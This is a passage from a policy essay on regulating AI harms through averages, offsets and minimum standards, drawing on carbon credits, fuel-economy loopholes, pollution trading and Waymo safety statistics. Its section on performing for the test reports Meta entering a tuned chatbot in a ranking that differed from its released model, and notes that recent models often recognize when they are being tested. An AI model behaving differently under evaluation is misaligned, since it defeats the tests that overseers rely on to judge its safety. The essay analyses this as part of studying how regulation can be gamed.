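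Baselines explain much of the shortfall. American forest owners could earn credits for holding more carbon than the average forest in their region, so owners who had logged lightly for decades were paid for trees they had never planned to cut. Cookstove sellers often relied on simple surveys to estimate how much people used the new stoves. When researchers in India gave efficient stoves to 96 randomly chosen households out of 187, they found no significant difference in firewood use between the two groups, and 40% of the households with new stoves still used their old ones.

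Later studies of forest credits reached similar results. Tang and colleagues studied 52 projects in 2025 and could link only 35 million of 228 million credits to real reductions, according to Asianet Newsable. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026), Swinfield, Williams and colleagues combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. Deforestation appeared to fall in 36 of them, though the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. Together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported.

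Defenders of the credits had blamed the evaluators' satellite maps, which they said missed some deforestation. Swinfield and colleagues found that the independent maps showed more forest loss inside the projects than the projects' own maps did. They traced the exaggeration to unrealistic forecasts and to the places that projects chose for comparison. One Peruvian project compared its forest, which took an average of 25.5 hours to reach, with land that took 13.8 hours. Loggers and farmers are more likely to clear forest they can reach easily, so the comparison made the project look more effective than it was.

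The researchers don't want to abandon the market. Swinfield calls it "one of the few mechanisms we have to protect tropical forests" in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* (2026). He and his colleagues recommend issuing credits only after independent assessors have compared the forest with similar land. The German biodiversity research center iDiv (2025) reports that Tang's team also wants to repair the scheme.

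A forest project that achieves a tenth of what it claims is still worth funding as a donation, but it is a bad offset. If an airline buys ten credits from it and emits ten tons that it would otherwise have cut, the atmosphere ends up with nine more tons.

### Steel for exhaust

Current EU law requires new cars sold from 2035 to emit no carbon dioxide from their tailpipes. On December 16, 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring carmakers instead to cut average emissions by 90% from the 2021 level, according to European Parliament's *CO2 emission performance standards for new light duty vehicles and vehicle labelling* (2025). Carmakers would offset the last 10% with credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU or for sustainable fuels. At that time the proposal was at the start of the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, and it needed approval from both the European Parliament and the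 Council, which represents national governments, to become law.

The exchange looks sound in one respect, since it trades carbon dioxide for carbon dioxide. But the steel credits may not represent additional cuts. A steelmaker might have cleaned up its plant anyway, and steelworks are already in the EU's carbon market, so a mill that emits less can sell its spare permits to another plant that emits more. Low-carbon steel also doesn't reduce the nitrogen oxides that people breathe from the remaining gasoline cars.

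### Lives saved by another product

An AI developer might make the bolder claim that its medical system saves so many lives that the law should tolerate some deaths from its companionship chatbot. Both sides of this exchange are at least counted in lives, so it avoids some of the problems of comparing arrests with illnesses. However, it still needs a baseline against which to measure the lives saved and lost.

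Suppose the medical system saves 1,000 lives a year in hospitals that would otherwise have bought a rival's product and saved 900, so only 100 of those lives are additional. If the law credits the developer with all 1,000 and permits one chatbot death for every two lives credited, it allows the chatbot to cause 500 deaths a year. If the chatbot causes that many, the net result is 500 lives saved, compared with 900 if the hospitals had bought the rival's system and the chatbot had caused no deaths.

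Better accounting could fix that error, but the developer would also have to show why it can't save the patients without endangering the chatbot's users. If the chatbot's profits pay for the medical research, a government that wants more medical AI could instead fund the research or pay more for the medical product, so the chatbot's users wouldn't have to bear the risk.

### Porat's two treatments

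The case for counting a benefit against a harm is stronger when both come from the same decision. In *Offsetting risks* (2007), Porat imagines a doctor choosing between two treatments. The first carries a 10% chance of harm valued at 5,000 to the patient's left arm, and the second a 10% chance of harm valued at 4,000 to the right arm. The treatments are otherwise equal, so the doctor should choose the second. If he carelessly chooses the first and the harm occurs, he must pay 5,000.

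Porat thinks the doctor should pay 1,000. If the doctor makes the same mistake with 100 patients, about 10 of them will suffer harm of 5,000 each, for a total of 50,000, whereas the better treatment would have caused about 40,000. His carelessness therefore adds 10,000 in harm, but the courts make him pay 50,000. Porat argues that this excessive liability leads doctors to practice defensive medicine. For example, an obstetrician might perform an unnecessary cesarean because its harms are harder to trace to her than those of a vaginal birth.

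The injured patient would receive only a fifth of her loss, and Porat would leave the rest to insurance. He expects objections from people who think a wrongdoer should repair the harm he caused. The philosopher Jules Coleman made such an objection in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*. He argued that negligence law has its own account of how duties and damages fit together, and that Porat's examples reveal no defect in it.

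Porat's principle also covers risks to other people. Suppose a driver rushing a wounded man to the hospital raises the risk to pedestrians by 500 and lowers the risk to his passenger by 400. If he hits a pedestrian, she would receive only a fifth of her damages because speeding helped someone else. In 2011 Porat suggested a compromise that would offset risks only when they fall on the same person. A patient might agree to such offsetting before treatment because it would give her doctor better incentives, but a pedestrian has no reason to. Simons (2007), analyzing negligence, sets out a similar position that permits weighing risks and benefits within one life but not between lives.

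*Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner, 2014) describes another way to handle benefits to third parties. If an act costs the victim 100 and benefits someone else by 80, the wrongdoer could pay the victim 100 and recover 80 from the person who benefited. The wrongdoer would bear the net cost of 20, and the victim would lose nothing. But collecting 80 from a wounded passenger, or from thousands of hospital patients, would often be impractical or cruel.

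These arguments apply best to choices within one AI product. Suppose a chatbot alerts parents whenever a teenager mentions suicide. The alerts might save some teenagers, but they might also lead others to hide their distress or put them at risk from a violent father. A developer has to count both the benefits and the harms to judge the feature. Perry (2024) argues that courts and scholars have mostly ignored the harm that precautions can do.

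Porat's principle wouldn't help the developer with the medical system. It covers only risks that the careless act itself reduces, and making a chatbot less careful doesn't reduce the risks to hospital patients. Even where the principle applies, it reduces the damages without making the careless act lawful.

### Moral offsetting

Philosophers have debated whether a good deed can make a harmful one permissible, mostly using carbon emissions as the example. Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, distinguishes a duty to improve the world from a duty of justice not to harm particular people. A surgeon who kills a visitor and uses the visitor's organs to save five patients improves the world but wrongs the visitor.

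Broome estimates that a year of a rich person's emissions shortens other people's lives by one or two days in total. Offsetting those emissions would cost a few hundred dollars, and the same money given to a tuberculosis charity could add years or decades to someone's life. Broome still concludes that the emitter should offset, because although the donation would do more good, she would still be harming the people her emissions affect. If she removes a ton of carbon for every ton she adds, Broome argues, she does no harm through climate change. The medical system is more like the tuberculosis donation than the carbon removal.

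Broome holds governments to a different standard because they must improve the world as well as act justly. Improving the world requires weighing benefits to some people against harms to others. An official can therefore prefer the policy that saves more lives without accepting that a company may kill one person because it has saved another.

Critics doubt that even carbon offsets avoid harm. *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, by John, Askell and Wilkinson, describes an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety measures that save at least as many people elsewhere. Almost everyone would say he still acts wrongly. John and colleagues argue that carbon offsetting has the same structure. As Broome himself later pointed out, weather is so chaotic that emitting a ton in one place and removing it in another will eventually produce different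 storms with different victims.

Barry and Cullity (2021) defend some offsets by assessing risk beforehand. They ask when a person may do something that raises a risk because they also do something that lowers it. They argue that removing carbon from the air often justifies a person's own emissions, but preventing someone else's emissions usually doesn't. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, doubts that this distinction matters so much.

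One objection to offsetting is that the people harmed and the people helped may be different. Barry and Cullity reply in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* that emitting and offsetting can change who eventually suffers without making anyone's prospects worse. If nobody can predict which storms will follow, each person may face the same risk as before. John and colleagues answer that this approach would also excuse some plainly wrong acts.

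The developer with the medical system fails even this more generous test, because its chatbot makes teenagers' prospects worse while the medical system improves those of hospital patients. The answer could change if the same people faced both effects. Suppose a memory feature raises each teenager's risk by 3 in 100,000 and a new crisis prompt lowers it by 5 in 100,000. Each teenager's risk then falls by 2 in 100,000, but the developer still has to justify the memory feature, which benefits from what Koopman and Widen call a "risk subsidy".

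### Doing without a harm target

Some critics would rather not use a number to decide whether an AI system is acceptable. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that regulating AI by its risks already involves a major choice to build and use the systems and then try to improve them. Regulators who start from that choice may never consider whether anyone should use a particular system at all. Kaminski wants them to look beyond the impact assessments that now dominate AI policy.

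Her argument counts against minimum standards as well as averages, because a minimum standard also permits any use that meets it. Consider software that infers workers' emotions from their faces. A regulator could require it to be right 95% of the time, but many workers would object to it even if it were never wrong. The EU AI Act bans most such software at work, however accurate it is. A ban also rules out benefits nobody has thought of yet, so it suits practices people object to in themselves better than practices that merely go wrong too often.

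Other rules give people procedural rights. If software rejects a woman's application for disability benefits, she could have a right to see the reasons and to have an official reconsider her case. Accuracy in other cases would not remove that right, even if the software were wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But the official might approve whatever the software decided, and a regulator would find that hard to detect without error rates.

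Liability leaves the valuation to a court after someone has been hurt. American negligence law often compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a safeguard would cost a developer $7 million and prevent $5 million of harm, the developer is not negligent under this test for leaving it out, and the people who are hurt bear the $5 million loss. Weil criticizes this test in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

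Kaminski acknowledges that lawmakers had reasons to turn to risk regulation instead of liability. AI often harms many people at once, victims may struggle to prove what caused their injuries, and some of the harm hasn't happened yet, so there is not yet anyone to sue. Liability also requires putting a price on unlike harms, since a court must decide what a lost arm or a month in jail is worth. But damages go to the person who was hurt, while an offset lets the developer keep that money in return for helping somebody else.

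## How firms game averages and minimum standards

A developer can also improve its harm figures without making anyone safer. Much of this gaming is legal. The best-documented cases come from cars, because researchers can check a manufacturer's reported figures by weighing or driving the vehicles. No AI law yet rewards a low average, so most of the AI examples are predictions, though developers have already gamed tests.

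### Changing the category

American fuel-economy law sets separate averages for each manufacturer's passenger cars and its light trucks, a category that covers its other light vehicles (NHTSA). In model year 2004, cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and light trucks 20.7. Counting a wagon that got 24 as a truck would therefore make both averages easier to meet. Subaru gave its 2005 Outback more ground clearance, which helped it qualify as a truck. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small car with removable rear seats, also counted as a truck.

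The light-truck category, whose criteria date from the late 1970s, is meant for cargo and work vehicles, but most of today's crossovers and SUVs carry passengers, according to S&P Global Mobility. Light trucks have grown from about a fifth of new American vehicles in 1975 to more than three-fifths. The easier target for light trucks explains only part of that growth, because buyers also like roomy vehicles.

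An AI developer could do something similar by reclassifying a use. Suppose the law has one pool for general uses and another, with a looser limit, for medical ones. In the example of the developer with three uses, general questions cause 1 harm per million sessions, companionship 10 and medical triage 200. If companionship counts as a general use, the general pool averages 1.8 and the medical pool 200. If the developer relabels companionship as mental health support and moves it to the medical pool, the averages fall to 1.0 and 29, even though the developer hasn't prevented any harm.

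This is a prediction, but companies already choose their words with legal categories in mind. American makers of mental health apps often call them wellness products, which face much lighter regulation than medical devices. The description is often accurate, which makes it harder to police the cases where it is inaccurate.

Relabeling a chatbot costs a developer less than raising a car's suspension costs a carmaker. The EU AI Act is vulnerable to relabeling because it classifies a system by the purpose its provider describes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would block the easiest method, in which a company excludes high-risk uses in its terms of service but promotes them in its marketing or examples. A product presented as suitable for almost anything would also count as high-risk unless the company consistently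 ruled out high-risk uses. The guidelines won't be binding even in final form.

### Changing the attribute

Some rules base each product's target on one of its features, which gives the manufacturer a reason to change that feature. Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the targets for 2010, a car weighing 1,265 kilograms had to travel 16 kilometers on a liter of fuel, while a car one kilogram heavier had to travel only 13.

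Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined whether these steps affected the weights of cars on sale. They found that models piled up at the weights where the target became easier. Without the rule, there should be about as many models just below a threshold as just above it. When Japan moved the thresholds, the pile-ups moved too. The data covered ten years and two changes in the rules, according to the energy research group E2e.

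In an early draft, Ito and Sallee found that about 10% of vehicles bunched at the thresholds. They estimated that the added weight cost $1,500 per affected car, or $700 million a year, because heavier cars do more harm to other people, for example in crashes. The gaming therefore created a new danger as well as weakening the fuel-saving rule.

The American targets based on footprint change gradually, so adding one more centimeter makes a carmaker's target only slightly easier. Because there is no cutoff, researchers can't look for cars clustered just above one.

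A regulator might allow an AI triage system more errors if its patients were sicker, since their cases are harder. The developer would then gain by recording patients as sicker than they were. This is a prediction about AI, but American health insurers already do something like it. Medicare, the public program for older people, pays private plans more for members with more serious diagnoses. The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton estimated in 2020 that private plans' members had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had under traditional Medicare.

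### Earning credit on paper

From model year 1993, American carmakers earned a fuel-economy bonus for vehicles that could run on E85, a fuel made mostly of ethanol, as well as on gasoline. The formula assumed that drivers would use E85 for half their miles, and it counted a gallon of E85 as 0.15 gallons of gasoline. A pickup that got 20 miles per gallon on gasoline and 15 on E85 therefore counted as getting 33. But owners rarely bought E85, and many lived far from a pump that sold it. Over 12,000 miles on gasoline alone, the pickup burned 600 gallons, but the formula counted 360.

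In *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, Anderson and Sallee (2011) used this loophole to estimate what a stricter standard would cost carmakers. A carmaker that can meet the standard either by adding ethanol equipment or by improving its engines will use the cheaper method until the two cost the same at the margin. Carmakers don't disclose the marginal cost of improving their engines, but researchers can infer it from the observable cost of the ethanol equipment. They estimated that raising the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost only $9 to $27 per vehicle. Congress limited the damage from the loophole by capping the bonus at 1.2 miles per gallon for each fleet.

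An AI rule could make the same mistake by rewarding safety features that few people use. Suppose a chatbot harms 500 teenagers a month, and an alert to parents would prevent 60% of those harms in families that turn it on. If the law assumes that half of families turn it on but only 5% do, the developer gets credit for protecting 150 teenagers a month when the alert protects 15. The other 135 credited reductions in harm never happened, like most of the emissions reductions behind carbon credits.

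No AI law awards credits like these yet, but a future law could base them on how many families had the alert switched on. EPA took this approach in its greenhouse gas standards, which from model year 2016 based the ethanol credit on evidence of how much E85 drivers actually used.

### Performing for the test

Regulators usually measure a car's fuel use in a laboratory, so a manufacturer can gain by improving the laboratory result without reducing fuel use on the road. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) compared European cars' official ratings with the fuel that Dutch drivers bought for them. The gap widened after the EU introduced carbon dioxide standards for cars. By model year 2014, cars used on average over 50% more fuel than their ratings indicated, according to the Cato Institute's summary of the research.

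About 65% of the apparent gain in fuel economy since the policy began was false. Across Europe, actual savings fell short of apparent savings by 30 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from 2010 to 2014, or $1.2 billion a year at the $40 a ton used in the calculation. Much of the gaming was probably legal, because the test rules let carmakers do things like pump up the tires and tape over gaps in the bodywork.

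In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers usually came out ahead when carmakers gamed the rules. Gaming costs a carmaker less than a better engine, and buyers got enough of the saving through lower prices to outweigh the harm of choosing a car on false information. Most of the loss fell on everyone affected by the extra carbon dioxide. An employer that buys a cheap hiring tool with flattering test results may also come out ahead, since the tool's errors fall on applicants.

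Volkswagen's cheating was illegal. Software in about 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognize an official emissions test. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Each car had to meet its own emission limit, so this kind of cheating threatens minimum standards as much as averages.

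AI developers have also entered one product in a test and released another. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. That version placed second, but the one Meta released to the public placed 32nd when it was ranked later. Meta had labeled its entry experimental, and LMArena measures how much people like a chatbot's answers, not how safe they are. A developer could do the same with a safety test, however. Recent models also often recognize when they are being tested, so test results may not predict how they behave in use.

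### Diluting the average

The simplest way to lower an average harm rate is to add harmless activity. The developer in the example has 3,800 harms in 1 billion sessions, or 3.8 per million. Suppose it launches an autocomplete tool that adds another billion sessions and no harms. The rate halves to 1.9, although the developer hasn't prevented any harms. If the legal limit is 3, the developer no longer has to spend $0.8 million a month preventing 800 harms. It could let total harms rise to 6,000 and still comply.

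Carmakers can do this too. In 2011 the sports-car maker Aston Martin began selling the Cygnet, a restyled Toyota city car, and many observers saw it as an attempt to lower the company's average emissions. Few people bought one. A software developer can avoid that problem by adding autocomplete to a product that people already use. It could also end each session after ten idle minutes, so that one long conversation counts as three.

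Dilution is still a prediction for AI, and it need not involve deceit. The developer may have built the autocomplete tool because it is useful, but a rule based on a simple average would still reward the developer as if the launch had made triage safer.

One remedy is for the regulator to weight each use by its share of sessions in a base year, much as a price index follows a fixed basket of goods. General questions would count for 90% of the average, companionship for 9% and triage for 1%. The average would be 3.8 with or without autocomplete. But it would also stay at 3.8 if triage doubled in size and caused 2,000 more harms, so the regulator would have to update the shares from time to time.

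Another remedy is to weight sessions by exposure, meaning the opportunity each one offers for serious harm. If an autocomplete session counted as a thousandth of an ordinary one, a billion of them would add only a million to the denominator, and the rate would barely move. But someone has to set the weights, and the developer would have a strong incentive to argue for high weights on its safest sessions.

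Separate pools would stop firms from using autocomplete to dilute triage's harm rate, but they would bring back the disputes over which pool a product belongs in. A limit on total harm makes dilution pointless, because adding harmless sessions doesn't reduce the 3,800 harms, though it can hold back a useful service as it grows. A backstop limit on triage would also help, since launching autocomplete wouldn't make that limit easier to meet.

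### Getting around a floor

Under a minimum standard, a developer gains nothing by doing better than the floor, so it may let its safer uses get worse until they only just pass. In the example, a floor of 3 harms per million left 1,200 harms, but only because general questions stayed at 1 per million. If the developer cut safety spending on general questions until their rate reached 3 per million, they would cause 2,700 harms instead of 900. The total would be 3,000, the same as under an average of 3 per million.

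A firm may also avoid a rule by staying just below the threshold where it applies. Many French labor rules begin at 50 employees, and economists have found unusually many French firms with 49. AI laws that apply above a certain level of revenue or training computation could produce a similar cluster.

Dilution can also work inside a single use. If the triage service also answered 10 million questions about pharmacy opening hours, its harm rate would fall from 200 to 100. Reaching a floor of 3 this way would take about 657 million extra questions, which a regulator would surely notice. Fewer would be enough to meet a looser limit, so the law has to define a use by what people ask and not just by which product they open.

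The EU AI Act contains a more direct way out. Under Article 6(3), a system that falls within a use on the high-risk list can escape classification as high-risk if it is intended for one of four limited roles:

- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
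- preparing for an assessment that falls within a listed use

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act after the July amendments, contains the conditions.

The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The original Act also required the database entry to include a short summary of the reasoning, but the European Union deleted that requirement in July to reduce paperwork. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, but a rejected job applicant can no longer expect to find a summary in the database.

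The Commission's draft guidelines would interpret the four conditions narrowly. A company couldn't escape the rules merely by adding a human reviewer, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains. Software that extracts information from résumés or schedules interviews could be exempt, but software that ranks applicants could not. A tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications may be exempt, but not if it works out the qualifications itself. A provider that meets one of the conditions doesn't have to show separately that its system poses little risk.

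Companies could exploit those distinctions by splitting a product. A company could divide a hiring tool into one module that extracts facts from résumés, another that compares them with the job description and a third that offers the best matches the earliest interviews, then claim an exemption for each. Under the draft guidelines, regulators would treat modules that together influence a high-risk decision as one system, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The same would apply to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Another law firm, Freshfields, notes that only genuinely separable components that don't contribute to that purpose could be excluded. The requirements for listed uses don't apply yet, so abuse of Article 6(3) is also only a prediction.

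### What cheating pays and who would notice

A firm that cheats saves what honest compliance would have cost. In the example, a floor of 3 and an average of 1.2 leave the same number of harms, but the floor costs almost twice as much to meet. A developer that faked its results completely would therefore gain almost twice as much under the floor. Averaging reduces the temptation to cheat because it makes honest compliance cheaper.

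But cheating on the minimum standard would be harder to hide than cheating on the average. The developer would have to conceal 1,970 of the 2,000 triage harms, and the hospitals treating those patients would probably notice. To fake an average of 1.2, it would have to conceal 2,600 of its 3,800 harms, but it could choose to hide all 1,800 in general questions and companionship, where no doctor is likely to be watching, and only 800 in triage. Hiding a harm lowers the average by the same amount in every use, so the developer will hide harms where records are poorest.

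Trading further increases the possible reward for faking improvements. Once a use has met its minimum standard, a firm gains nothing by faking more improvement unless it can sell the excess as credits. In 2009 and 2010, the owner of a Maryland company sold about $9 million of renewable fuel credits for biodiesel he had never made.

Outsiders can also check a minimum standard more easily than an average. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving two of its cars with measuring equipment on board. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens without OpenAI's internal records. Such tests could not check an average, which depends on how many sessions each use had and how many of them went wrong. Usually only the developer has those figures.

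Minimum standards lose much of this advantage when they rely on a firm's own classification of its product. An outsider can test whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, but can't easily judge a claim that the tool only does preparatory work without seeing the firm's reasons. Splitting a product into modules makes this worse, since each may look harmless when tested alone.

A loophole can stay open even after people notice it. Anyone who read the ethanol formula could see that it gave carmakers credit for fuel their customers weren't buying. Claiming the credit was legal because Congress had written it into the statute. In 2007 Congress decided to phase it out, but carmakers could still claim it until model year 2019.

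## What a regulator can measure and enforce

An average takes more data to enforce than a per-use floor, and an inaccurate figure for one use can change the result for the whole firm. Pollution regulators had good data in the sulfur dioxide market and poor data in the lead program, so comparing them helps show what enforcement requires.

### A monitor on every boiler

The law behind the sulfur dioxide market, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, requires power companies to install instruments that continuously measure each generating unit's emissions. If data are missing and the owner can't explain what happened, EPA assumes that the unit ran without pollution controls throughout the gap, so an owner gains nothing by letting a monitor break. EPA also checks the gases that companies use to calibrate the monitors and the competence of the people who test smokestacks.

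EPA records who holds each permit in an electronic register, and anyone can open an account to buy and sell permits, according to a government filing on omb.report. Under the definitions in eCFR, each plant has until March 1 to obtain enough permits to cover the previous year's emissions. If it falls short, it automatically owes a fine for every excess ton, and EPA deducts the same number of permits from a later year's allocation. Congress set the fine at $2,000 a ton in 1990 and tied it to inflation. PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025) gives the 2026 fine as about $5,200 a ton, so a plant that is 100 tons short would owe about $520,000 and lose 100 future permits. EPA doesn't have to prove carelessness or harm.

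Every plant in the program held enough permits in 2022, according to EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023). Compliance was easy because total emissions were by then far below the cap. The system is also expensive. PolicyRisk's *EPA Renews Acid-Rain Paperwork, Keeping the Forms Coming* (2025) puts the cost of monitoring and reporting at $286 million a year for about 1,195 respondents, or roughly $240,000 each.

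No instrument can measure a chatbot's harms in this way. Suppose software reviews a million sessions from the developer with three uses and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The developer's staff would have to search about 10,000 false alarms for about four real harms. They would also miss harms that occur after the session ends, such as when a triage service tells a man with a heart attack to go to bed. But an AI regulator could copy the rule on missing data and assume the worst plausible harm rate for any use for which a developer failed to keep records.

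### Lead by self-report

EPA ran the lead program using quarterly reports from refiners, which are closer to what an AI regulator would probably have to rely on. *Vehicle Emissions* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the banking of lead allowances. EPA checked the refiners' arithmetic and compared buyers' and sellers' accounts of each trade. It was not required to verify how much leaded gasoline a refinery made or how much lead it used, the two figures that determined how much the refinery could bank.

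Refiners had already misreported both. Before banking began, employees at one refinery overstated its production for four quarters, which let it use about 300 million grams more lead than allowed. EPA learned of this only because the company discovered the fraud and reported it.

The auditors sampled 374 reports from the second quarter of 1985 and found errors in 35% of them. Most of the errors were harmless, but 53 reports would have created about 5 million grams of unearned allowances if EPA had not corrected them. If the other reports were similar, the total would be about 10 million grams, or 0.2% of the 5 billion that refiners banked that quarter. This suggests that honest mistakes had little effect on the total, but it is weaker evidence that fraud was rare, because a refinery that invented its production figures consistently could file a report with no visible errors.

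As a partial check, GAO compared the production figures that 160 refineries gave EPA with those they gave the Department of Energy. For 146 of them, the EPA figure was lower or no more than 10% higher. EPA couldn't run this check itself because the department treated each refinery's data as confidential.

The program was also slow. The number of companies filing reports had more than doubled, to about 900, while EPA had one person reviewing the reports by hand and two part-time staff handling the computer work. In June 1986, almost six months after refiners could no longer bank more lead, EPA still didn't know how much they had banked. It had identified 25 potential violations but acted on none of them, because it had not yet written an enforcement policy.

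In one of the cases, a refinery calculated its surplus with the old limit of 1.1 grams per gallon instead of the new limit of 0.5, then sold allowances it hadn't earned. EPA told the buyer not to use them but had not decided whether to penalize the buyer, the seller or both. An AI law that allowed trading would need to establish in advance whom to penalize for invalid credits. A developer that averaged only across its own uses would be solely responsible for any error.

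### How many sessions are enough

Even with complete and honest records, a regulator needs enough data to tell a low harm rate from good luck. If a use harms 3 people per million sessions, the chance of seeing no harm in a million sessions is about 5%. A regulator that checks a million sessions and finds no harm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 per million. In general, showing at that confidence that a rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* sessions with no harm. A backstop limit of 150 per million is much easier to check because it takes only 20,000 sessions.

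Each harm that does occur raises the number of sessions needed.

| Harms observed | Sessions needed to show a rate below 3 per million | Sessions needed to show a rate below 150 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 20,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 million | 32,000 |
| 2 | 2.1 million | 42,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 70,000 |
| 10 | 5.7 million | 113,000 |

The regulator has to set the number of sessions beforehand, because a developer that could keep testing until its results looked good would pass too often.

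A strict floor may be impossible to verify in small uses. If 20,000 speakers of a language each ask a medical chatbot five questions a year, collecting a million sessions will take ten years, and the developer will have replaced the model several times by then. The regulator could check a looser limit of 150 per million sessions in about ten weeks.

Large violations are much easier to detect. Medical triage in the example causes 200 harms per million sessions. If it met a floor of 3 per million, a regulator checking 10,000 randomly chosen sessions would have about a 3% chance of finding any harm. At the actual rate, the regulator should expect to find two harms.

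Even a regulator that enforces only an average would benefit from collecting data on each use. Drawing one random sample from all the developer's sessions looks simpler, but a sample of a million would include only about 10,000 triage sessions, and about 3.8 harms in all. Almost half the time, it would contain three or fewer harms by chance, and the developer would appear to meet an average of 3 when it didn't. The regulator would get a better estimate by sampling triage more heavily, because more than half the harms occur there, and then adjusting for triage's small share of sessions.

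Incomplete reporting weakens all these results. If only half of all harms reach the regulator, a million sessions without a report show only that the true rate is below 6 per million. Showing that it is below 3 per million takes 2 million such sessions. If nobody knows what share of harms goes unreported, no number of sessions can put a useful upper limit on the true rate. Reporting may also be less complete for companionship than for triage, which would make companionship look safer than it is.

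Floors also produce false alarms when a regulator tests many uses at once. Suppose the regulator declares a breach whenever a use's results are so bad that they would occur only 5% of the time at the legal limit. If 100 uses are all exactly at the limit, about five will fail by chance, and at least one almost certainly will. A single test of the firm's average avoids this problem. The regulator could retest the five on new data and would then usually clear them all, but if any were dangerous, their users would remain at risk in the meantime. It could instead demand stronger evidence before declaring any breach, but then it would miss more real breaches.

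### From 1 million miles to 271 million

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to driverless cars in 2016. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to do that. If the cars were 20% safer, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it, or about 500 years with the same fleet. They concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended other kinds of testing, pilot programs, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

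Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time, with a person ready to take over. Waymo, the project's successor, has now covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, just short of the 275 million in the calculation. But the 275 million assumes no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

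Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a regulator needs far fewer miles of driving to measure them. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would probably be enough to show a 20% reduction in reported injuries. Waymo has passed that distance and reports a reduction in injury crashes of about 80%.

The mileage formula is unreliable when it predicts very few deaths. For cars 80% safer than human drivers, it gives about 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed even if nobody dies. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes this kind of error to a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with ten or fewer fatal crashes. A regulator measuring rare AI harms would also need a method that works for small counts.

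Outsiders have checked part of Waymo's record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers' in Austin. Waymo was new to the city then, so that result may rest on few crashes. The company now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers have.

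Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. But Waymo worked on that study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so the study is less independent than the institute's.

These checks are possible partly because NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including minor ones, since 2021. The federal reports don't include the total distance each company drives, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses the reports from every company, so it can compare the types of crash the companies have, but not how often they crash.

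Incident counts can mislead without a measure of how much a product is used. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), monthly reports of automated-vehicle incidents rose slightly over time, while incidents per million miles fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the mileage data covered only California, while the incident data also included other places. A law requiring AI developers to report incidents should therefore also require them to report how much people use each product.

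### What other companies publish

No chatbot developer appears to publish a harm rate as complete as Waymo's. OpenAI's estimates of suicidal conversations don't measure how many people its product harmed.

Social media companies have more experience with such measurements. Meta, which owns Facebook, has estimated since 2018 what share of views goes to posts that break its rules, and YouTube began publishing a similar figure in 2021. The accounting firm EY audited Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found that Meta had stated them fairly. This kind of audit can show that a company followed its own method, but not that its rules cover the posts that hurt people most.

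The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the results. They must also publish indicators of how often their automated moderation makes mistakes, broken down by official EU language, so a company can't use accurate moderation in English to hide frequent mistakes in Maltese.

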